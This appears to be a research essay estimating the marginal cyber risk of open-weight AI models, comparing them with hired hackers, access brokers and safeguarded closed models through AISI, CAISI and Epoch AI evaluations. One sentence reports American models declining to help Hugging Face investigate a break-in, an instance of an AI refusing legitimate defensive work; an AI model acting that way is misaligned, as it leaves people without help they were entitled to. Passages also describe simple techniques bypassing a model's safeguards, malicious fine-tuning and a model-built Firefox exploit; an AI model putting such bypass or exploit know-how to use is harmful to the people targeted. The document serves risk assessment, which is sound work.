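Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, published cyber time horizons in 2026 based on 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate. According to the main results quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was also 5.7 months behind the closed models.

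The result depends heavily on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the model may use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million tokens to ten million. A determined attacker could pay for the larger budget, so the lower figure understates how much the model could help.

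The professionals addressed a weakness in earlier work. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus, measured a horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he admitted that his human times had relied heavily on AI assistance instead of professional measurements. Some came from the first team to solve a contest challenge, and in a discussion of the original study Peters agreed that these are the times of the fastest team, not of a typical expert. If a typical expert needs an hour for a task that the winners finished in ten minutes, a model that solves it gets credit for only ten minutes of work.

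Even a government laboratory has few good measurements of how long experts take on long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that staff timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those while being timed. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI now needs longer tasks, which will take even more expert time to calibrate.

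Human groups stay small partly because experts' time is expensive. On Manifund, a research funding platform, Peters put payments to the study's expert participants at about $10,000, out of roughly $70,000 for the published work. Lin and colleagues spent $20,000 on their ten testers.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support strong claims about models. They wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and applied it to 115 published ones. For a cyber experiment, the most important details are who the people were, what they were paid, how long they worked and whether they could use AI. A flat fee like the one in the ARTEMIS study gives a tester little reason to keep looking after the first few findings, whereas a criminal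 earns more by going further.

Time horizons are easy for policymakers to understand, but they do not include the price or availability of an expert. Three hours of expert work at $60 an hour costs about $180, but a novice cannot hire an expert to commit a crime at that rate. The $180 figure therefore makes hiring an attacker look like a cheaper alternative to using a model than it is.

### What happened when researchers hired hackers

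The best evidence on buying an attack comes from *Hack for Hire* (Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2019), in which researchers posed as customers and asked 27 services to break into the Gmail accounts of fictional victims. Each victim had an account full of adapted real emails, a phone number for login codes, a website and an invented spouse or colleague. Google shared its records of every login attempt, so the researchers did not have to rely on the sellers' claims.

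| What the service did | Number of services |
|---|---|
| Never replied | 10 |
| Replied but declined the job | 9 |
| Asked for money and made no attempt | 3 |
| Tried to break in | 5 |

One of the three scams showed a loading bar on a *Matrix*-style background, then asked for payment to decrypt a password it had never obtained.

The researchers commissioned attacks on 34 accounts, hiring some services more than once. The five working services tried to break into 11 of these accounts, and the record of final prices lists five successes. The success rate of hiring is the product of two rates:

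*success rate of hiring = share of jobs that sellers attempt × success rate of those attempts*

A customer who doesn't know which of these sellers are honest would succeed about 15 per cent of the time (11/34 × 5/11), and one who does know would succeed about 45 per cent of the time. If a novice with an open-weight model could get into 40 per cent of such accounts (an invented figure), the uplift would be 25 percentage points over the uninformed customer and slightly below zero over the informed one.

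An uninformed customer can improve their chances by trying more than once. Most of the services charged only on success, so a failed attempt took time but little money. If each job had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, a customer who tried five would have a 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56 per cent chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, since nearly all the services used phishing and would fail against the same defences.

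Successful jobs cost between $100 and $460. The final price often differed from the advertised one, and one service that advertised $123 charged $383. Sellers doubled their prices when they found that an account required a code sent by text message. The most capable got past this requirement with a fake Google login page that captured both the password and the code. Physical security keys would have stopped this attack.

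Mirian and colleagues concluded that the hack-for-hire market was small and immature. Their evidence is seven years old and concerns only email accounts, so it does not show what a hired break-in to a company would cost. But their method could supply the hired-attacker group that uplift experiments lack. Researchers could have novices with a model and hired services try to break into the same fictional accounts, then compare the results.

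### What governments pay

A customer with more money can buy a far better service. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for China's security ministries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each inbox it hacked, had more than 100 employees at times, and took in tens of millions of dollars in revenue. According to the indictment, it charged extra to analyse what it had stolen. These are allegations, and the defendants remain at large.

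The lowest of these prices is more than 20 times the highest that Mirian and colleagues paid. The alleged targets included foreign ministries, American government agencies and critics of the Chinese government, many of which are harder to attack than an ordinary Gmail account. For a government that already has a contractor like i-Soon, the right comparison is with that contractor, not the retail sellers.

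### Buying access instead of an attack

Many criminals buy access to company networks from *initial access brokers*, who have already broken in. The buyers are often gangs that deploy ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The security company ZeroFox notes that brokers take over much of the reconnaissance and intrusion work, which usually takes weeks.

Prices are low but hard to average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports on a study by the security company Rapid7 of three criminal forums in the second half of 2024. In that study, 39 per cent of sales were priced between $500 and $1,000, and the average was just over $2,700. When Rapid7 repeated the study a year later with two more forums, the average asking price was $113,275.

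DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* attributes the 40-fold jump in the average asking price to a few very large listings, mostly on one of the added forums, and puts typical access at hundreds to a few thousand dollars. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found an average offer of about $671 in 2025, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The median is the relevant price for a baseline, and all of these figures are asking prices from sellers who also describe their own goods.

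A buyer of access usually cannot choose the victim. This suits a ransomware gang, which will attack anyone who can pay, but it doesn't help someone with a grudge against one company unless access to that company happens to be for sale.

Access is also only part of an attack, so a model could replace the broker at that stage and add to the broker's work in later ones. Claude Mythos Preview's Windows exploits, for example, need an ordinary account on the machine, which a broker may be able to supply for a few hundred dollars. An experiment that starts outside the network would miss this combination of bought access and model exploits, while one that starts inside would leave out the price of access.

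Criminals can also rent ransomware. Under *ransomware as a service*, developers supply the software and customers carry out the attacks. Customers typically pay a fee or a share of the ransom. According to TechRepublic's *What It Costs to Hire a Hacker on the Dark Web* (2026), this lets criminals with little technical skill launch sophisticated attacks. A trial in which a model writes ransomware for a novice therefore needs a control group that could, at least hypothetically, rent it.

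### Costs beyond the fee

A buyer first has to find a seller. Of the 27 services in the Gmail study, 21 advertised in Russian, five in English and one in Chinese. All five services that attempted a break-in advertised in Russian. The researchers had native speakers to translate for them and found sellers partly through the abuse teams of large internet companies, but most services still didn't reply or refused the job. A novice working alone in English would have contacted five services, none of which attempted a break-in.

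A buyer who hires an attacker has to trust a criminal. No court will enforce the contract, and paying in advance invites fraud. The attacker can also raise the price halfway through, keep a copy of the stolen data or sell it to someone else. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-Soon sometimes hacked victims on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to several different government bureaus.

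The most serious drawback of hiring an attacker may be exposure to the police. Hiring someone creates a witness, a payment record and a set of messages, any of which can reach investigators if the seller is arrested or turns out to be an undercover officer. The i-Soon charges named two Chinese police officers who had allegedly directed the hacks, along with the company's staff. The officers risk little because they live in a country that will not extradite them, but most private customers do not have that protection. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs no accomplice, an advantage that comparisons of success rates do not measure.

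Finally, hiring takes time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) classifies attackers, partly by how long they can pursue a goal, to inform decisions about open-weight releases. A patient attacker can wait for good conditions, learn from failures, and work through several dishonest sellers, but one who wants to use a new flaw before defenders install the fix does not have time for this.

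### Which attackers could hire instead

For states with contractors and for criminal groups with money and contacts, the hired baseline is high, so most of the uplift would be in the number of victims. A contractor charges for each inbox and has a limited staff, while copies of a model can work in parallel. Ransomware gangs can buy access to a network cheaply, so most of the possible uplift for them is in what they do once inside.

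The hired-attacker baseline is nearly irrelevant for a novice with no money or criminal contacts, and for anyone who cannot risk another person knowing about the attack. It matters somewhat more for a person with a few hundred dollars who wants to get into one particular email account, because they could hire someone, although that option is slow and unreliable.

Models have also begun to compete with the programmers who supply malicious code. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on these programmers even to exploit known flaws, and that Claude Code can now write and run such code on demand. If sellers use the same models, their prices may fall and their reliability may improve. The 2019 success rates and the 2024 prices would then describe a largely pre-AI market, and researchers who hired a hacker today would probably be hiring a person with an AI agent.

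## Closed models as the baseline

A closed model is the most informative baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Attackers can already use closed models, either by subscribing to one or by hiring a hacker whose AI agent may well run on one. These models offer advice, write working code and can carry out an attack step by step, so any advantage an equally capable open model has over them must come from the controls its developer gave up by publishing the weights.

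Ideally, researchers would give one group a model's weights and another group the same model through a monitored service. In practice they usually compare an open model from one developer with a closed model from another, so the result mixes the effect of openness with any difference in capability.

### How much protection the attacker faces

A closed model has two layers of protection: its trained refusals, and the screening, monitoring and bans of the service around it. Attackers differ in how much of this they can get past, and some cannot reach the model at all, so the closed baseline has three versions:

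| Closed model | What the comparison measures | Who has this alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | What a customer of the public service can do | Most attackers |
| Safeguards off | The most the model can do | Attackers who always get past the safeguards |
| Access for selected organisations only | What approved users can do | Insiders at those organisations, or a thief |

Safeguards sometimes fail, so most attackers fall between the first two rows. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic has itself documented criminals and spies using its closed models to run attacks. If *p* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and the rest fall back on their next-best option, then:

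*baseline success rate = p × success rate with safeguards off + (1 − p) × success rate with the next-best option*

Suppose attackers succeed 50 per cent of the time with an open model, 70 per cent with a stronger closed model whose safeguards are off, and 20 per cent with older tools. These figures are invented.

- If the safeguards always hold, the baseline is 20 per cent and the open model adds 30 percentage points.
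- If they fail for half of the attackers, the baseline is 45 per cent and the open model adds 5 points.
- If they fail for more than 60 per cent, the closed model is the better choice on average, and the open model helps only the attackers whom the safeguards stop.

A long attack gives safeguards many chances to stop it. If they have a 5 per cent chance of ending the attack at each step, a 32-step attack gets through only 0.95³² = 19 per cent of the time. A test of single requests would therefore overstate how much a closed model helps with a whole attack.

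When a closed model is restricted to approved users, the baseline for outsiders is the best public model, however capable the restricted one is. Publishing the weights of a model as capable as the restricted one would then give outsiders the full difference in capability between the restricted model and the best public model, while approved users would gain little.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used a closed model to help decide whether to publish gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method called *malicious fine-tuning*. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. OpenAI then compared the result with closed and open models.

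Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model and one of the five in RAND's trial. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for cybersecurity, so it could treat gpt-oss as below that level too. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and concluded that it might add marginally to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

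OpenAI used o3 as a reference point for its own threshold, not as the attacker's alternative. Although gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it could still have helped an attacker whom o3's safeguards stopped. The comparison with other open models better shows what that attacker would have gained, since anyone could already download those models.

The training made the test stricter than testing the released model would have been. Few attackers could match OpenAI's expertise, so the result is probably close to an upper limit for 2025. A fair comparison would give the other open models the same training. Comparing gpt-oss with models that lacked it would overstate how much gpt-oss added, which makes OpenAI's conclusion of little added risk more convincing.

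### AISI's comparison of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute measured the gap between open and closed models on two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner and 8 suited an expert with at least ten years' experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

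The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Closed match on the narrow tasks | Closed match on the range | Cost of a full range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
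| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months comes from these results. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence than the narrow task results because it has fewer ranges. When a model stalls partway through a range, AISI also cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

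A full run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 for $46, so an attacker switching to it would save about $39 a run without losing much capability. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1,000 would buy 840 runs instead of 11, but most would stall early. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models elsewhere.

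Safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests of the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but AISI could still test it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It placed GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Two of its benchmarks show how far GLM-5.2 was behind the strongest closed models of the time:

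| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the fix for each. The model earns partial credit for every stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

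CAISI ran the closed models in this table with their surrounding safeguards off but left each model's trained refusals in place. The scores show roughly what the models can do, and an ordinary customer of the closed models would get less. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks, which defenders also carry out. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not train the refusals away.

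*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed two weeks later. It assessed a model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that had not yet published the weights. The two institutes again ran the American models with their surrounding safeguards off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
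| Flaws on which the model took full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 per cent figure and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Whether Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 depends on what counts as success. It scored 8 points higher on ExploitBench, but neither model ever took full control, so an attacker who needed a finished exploit would have gained nothing on these 41 flaws. GLM-5.2's score was 3 points higher than in CAISI's earlier report, so small differences may not mean much.

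Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. If the true rate was 10 per cent, an attacker would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs, but only on a network where nobody reacts to the failures. The Last Ones is a cyber range with no active defenders and a planted path to the end.

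The security company Irregular found the same order in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 often finished the early stages of an attack but solved no challenge in one of Irregular's test suites, while Kimi K3 sustained long attacks much more reliably. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 had no verified solutions either.

Closed models' safeguards may also affect how capable open models become. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of *distilling* an Anthropic model, meaning training Kimi K3 on that model's outputs. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so few such answers would reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an allegation, and a developer can also teach a model hacking skills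 directly.

### What a lag in months measures

Researchers calculate the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as the open one:

*lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with the same score*

The estimates for 2026 are close together, although they come from different tests:

| Estimate | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
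| AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, length of tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in general capabilities at four months. Open models therefore seem further behind on hacking than on other work, though the two figures come from different indexes and dates.

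The capability gap created by a six-month lag depends on how fast closed models are improving. Lyptus found that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 5.7 months. At that rate, a model that is six months behind can handle tasks about half as long (2^(6 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 2.1). If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a wider gap. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

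CAISI also reports the gap in points, where 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance, a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance. The point gap measures the difference in capability without relying on release dates.

None of these lag figures compares attackers or accounts for how many people can use each model, whether they could run it, or how well their targets are defended. For someone blocked by the closed models' safeguards, the best open model may already be the most capable one available, and so an advantage despite its lag. Open and closed models may both matter little to a state team with its own exploits. Defenders benefit from a six-month lead only if they use it to find and fix flaws.

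### The release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which narrowed the gap. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0 per cent, and completing 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 on ExploitGym, a six-hour test.

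Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the whole improvement to further training of the model underlying GLM-5.2, and reports that the new model's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. This complicates the open-weight baseline, because GLM-5.2 was already public and someone with enough computing power and expertise could in principle have trained it to a similar level. Hardly any criminals have those resources, but a state might, and the new weights would mainly save it time and money.

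Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those chosen by a few companies. eWeek reports that Z.ai said it had identified 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects. Safeguards also recently obstructed a defender. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help. Safeguards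 on the closed baseline therefore weaken some defenders as well as attackers, so a calculation that counts only the attackers will overstate the risk of openness.

Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, took the opposite view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and never bypassed those of the Claude models they tested. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

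These tests suggest that *p* in the formula above is high for GLM-5.3 and low for Claude, at least against simple techniques. A determined attacker might do better against Claude than the tests suggest. For GLM-5.3, the exact value of *p* hardly matters once an attacker has the weights.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of the restricted version of the baseline. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues credit those defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

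Some commentators thought the restriction would achieve little. In June, Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter that advances in open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Saxe reasoned that a weaker model that criminals can run privately could matter more than a stronger one they cannot use. He thought no single task limits most cybercrime, so an agent that helps with many tasks could transform it without being the best at any.

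Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further in early October. He argued that GLM-5.3 had by then reached roughly the level of Mythos, and that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model. He thought security incidents would have risen, but that this would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

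The claim that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos is partly right. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately. But Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, would put it level with models released before Mythos Preview.

A month is also a short time to look for harm. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation is 80 days. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not know which model the attackers used.

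The more serious problem is that Lambert used events in September to judge a release in April. By September, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. If they had fixed the most dangerous ones, the quiet after GLM-5.3's release was partly due to the restriction he thought unnecessary. If most of the flaws were still unpatched, the quiet is better evidence for his view. To settle this, we would need to know how many of the 10,000 flaws defenders had fixed by the end of August, and how many of them an open Mythos would have let attackers find first.

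### The Firefox exploit

The most concrete evidence against Lambert came at the end of October in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox during the *patch gap*, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out.

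For each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The safeguards of Z.ai and the other companies hosting the model never intervened.

This is a more complete attack than the exploits that Mythos Preview built for Firefox's JavaScript engine alone. The success rates measure different things, however. Anthropic counted the flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit, while Ament and colleagues counted the releases that GLM-5.3 could break, which took only one usable combination of flaws per release. If a release contained ten fixes and a model had an independent 10 per cent chance of exploiting each, it would break the release 65 per cent of the time. An attacker cares about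 the rate per release, so Epoch AI's measure is closer to the real threat.

Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 for each of six releases, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. A first-time attacker would probably spend between $1,000 and $17,000, and someone who repeated the attack every week would spend close to $1,000 each time. The setup imitated an unsophisticated hacker's resources, but professional researchers designed it, so the experiment does not show that a novice could do the same.

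Attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later releases should be harder to break. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

The experiment had no group using a closed model, so it is uncertain how much openness contributed. GLM-5.3 added the whole capability if safeguards would have stopped an attacker from doing this with every public closed model, but much less if the attacker could have bypassed them. Anthropic's bypass tests favour the first possibility, but they did not use this task. Ament and colleagues made no claim about how open models will change the balance between attack and defence.

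### Lambert's reconsideration and later evidence

Lambert returned to his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). In the weeks since he first made it, a run of critical flaws in widely used software had led some people to call the month "Black October". He still largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

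He still objected to stronger claims, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He thought Epoch AI's Firefox work illustrated how many things have to go right for an attacker, who must still get victims to visit the malicious page. That is a fair point about a single exploit, but criminals have long experience of luring people to web pages.

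Black October is weak evidence for either side, because a surge in disclosures does not show which models found the flaws or whether attackers or defenders were running them. Reports of real attacks are equally hard to interpret. Axios mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found attackers using open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

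In other tests, GLM-5.3 did better than earlier open models but worse than the best closed ones. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

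Moonshot AI announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's offensive capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Ament and colleagues nevertheless thought, from early benchmark data, that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at work like the Firefox attack. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights by 4 November.

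Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro as released cannot show how much the reduction achieved, because anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Evaluators would need to try this themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and record the time and money it took. They would also need to run GLM-5.3 on the same tasks, since attackers can already download it. If restoring the skills took more time and money than using GLM-5.3 and gave no better results, Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little for attackers, even if the best closed models remained months ahead of both.

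## Calculating marginal risk against each baseline

The experiments behind these baselines used different models, tasks and participants, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the baseline. To illustrate that effect with invented numbers, suppose that a novice with a new open-weight model completes 48 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and that researchers also measure the novice's completion rate with each alternative.

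### Five results for one model

| What the novice has instead of the open model | Success rate | Uplift from the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 48 − 10 = 38 points |
| Web search, scanners and Metasploit | 18% | 48 − 18 = 30 points |
| All of these and an exploit database | 30% | 48 − 30 = 18 points |
| A closed model | 45% | 48 − 45 = 3 points |
| A hired professional | 70% | 48 − 70 = −22 points |

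Small uplifts, such as the 3 points over the closed model, are the easiest to get wrong. Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm a model can do later. If further training raised the novice's success rate from 48 to 55 per cent, the uplift over search would grow by less than a fifth, from 38 to 45 points, while the uplift over the closed model would more than triple, from 3 to 10.

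The marginal risk from an attacker who can afford a professional is zero, not −22. The experiment produces a negative number because researchers tell one group to use the model and give the other a professional. Outside the experiment, this attacker will keep hiring the professional and succeed 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the model is released. The release could reduce the risk only if attackers overestimated the model and gave up a better option for it.

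### The best-option rule

Since attackers normally choose whichever option works best for them, the calculation for any one attacker is:

*marginal risk = value of the best affordable option with the model − value of the best affordable option without it*

The value can be a success rate, an amount of money or anything else the attacker cares about. An option is not "affordable" if the attacker cannot use it or is unwilling to risk using it, whatever its price.

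If success is all that matters, a novice who can use everything in the table except the professional has a baseline of 45 per cent, and the open model adds 3 percentage points. If the closed model's developer bans the novice, the baseline falls to 30 per cent and the open model adds 18 points.

The rule also changes how to average over different attackers. Imagine that the exploit database is the best alternative for 60 per cent of attackers, the closed model for 30 per cent and the professional for 10 per cent:

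- With the rule: 0.6 × 18 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 11.7 points.
- With the raw uplifts: 0.6 × 18 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × (−22) = 9.5 points.

The second calculation is too low because it lets attackers who would ignore the model cancel out some of the gains of those who would use it.

### Why a larger baseline usually lowers the uplift

When the options only replace one another, adding one to the baseline can never raise the measured uplift. If *m* is the success rate with the model and *b* is the best rate without it:

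*marginal risk = max(m, b) − b*

Here max means the larger of the two numbers. As *b* rises from 10 to 18, 30 and 45 per cent, the result falls from 38 percentage points to 30, 18 and 3. The result is zero for any *b* of 48 per cent or more.

This reasoning fails if a tool makes the model more useful. Suppose a weaker novice can find published exploits but seldom gets them to run. The model can adapt an exploit to the target but is not good at writing one from scratch.

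| | Web search only | Web search and published exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 15% |
| With the model | 25% | 48% |
| Uplift | 15 points | 33 points |

Adding published exploits to the baseline more than doubles the uplift, because they add 23 points for people with the model and only 5 for people without it. In the earlier four-group example, attack tools helped people without the model more than people with it, so the uplift fell.

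The best-option rule still works in these cases if the analyst lists "the model with published exploits" as an option that exists only after the release. The same applies to a hired professional who uses the open model. If that professional succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the model and 70 per cent without it, the release adds 10 percentage points for an attacker who can hire, even though the model alone is worse than the professional. Such a gain is plausible because ARTEMIS and the human testers missed different flaws on the same university network. The zero in the first example therefore assumes that the professional gains nothing from the model.

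### Adding a budget

Success rates don't account for price. Suppose the professional charges $5,000 per attempt and the open model costs $20 to run. That $20 is less than half of what AISI paid for a full cyber range run with GLM-5.2.

*cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate*

- Professional: $5,000 ÷ 0.70 = about $7,140.
- Open model: $20 ÷ 0.48 = about $42.

The model is about 170 times cheaper by this measure. An attacker with $5,000 could hire the professional once and expect 0.7 successes, or run the model against 250 targets and expect 120. The comparison strongly favours the model on cost, although it gave −22 points on success rate.

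Cost per success is a suitable measure for an attacker who will accept any target, but it can mislead when there is only one. If each attempt independently has a 52 per cent chance of failing, a second attempt raises the model's chance of success to 1 − 0.52² = 73 per cent, higher than the professional's, for $40. If the model instead always fails on the same 52 per cent of systems, further attempts don't help and the professional is still the better choice. Researchers can find out which case is closer by running the model several times on each task and reporting its success rate on each.

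The attacker could also try the model first and hire the professional only if it fails. The expected cost is then $20 + 0.52 × $5,000 = $2,620. If the professional could break into every system that the model can, overall success would stay at 70 per cent and a study that measured only success would report no uplift, but the attacker would still save an average of $2,380 per job. The saving depends on the failed attempt not alerting the target.

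Whether hiring is the attacker's best option depends on what the attack is worth to them:

*value = success rate × what a success is worth − cost of the attempt*

The next table applies this to an attacker who has $5,000 and a free exploit database but no access to a closed model.

| What a success is worth | Exploit database | Professional | Open model | Value added by the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
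| $1,000 | $300 | −$4,300 | $460 | $160 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $4,780 | $1,780 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $65,000 | $47,980 | $0 |

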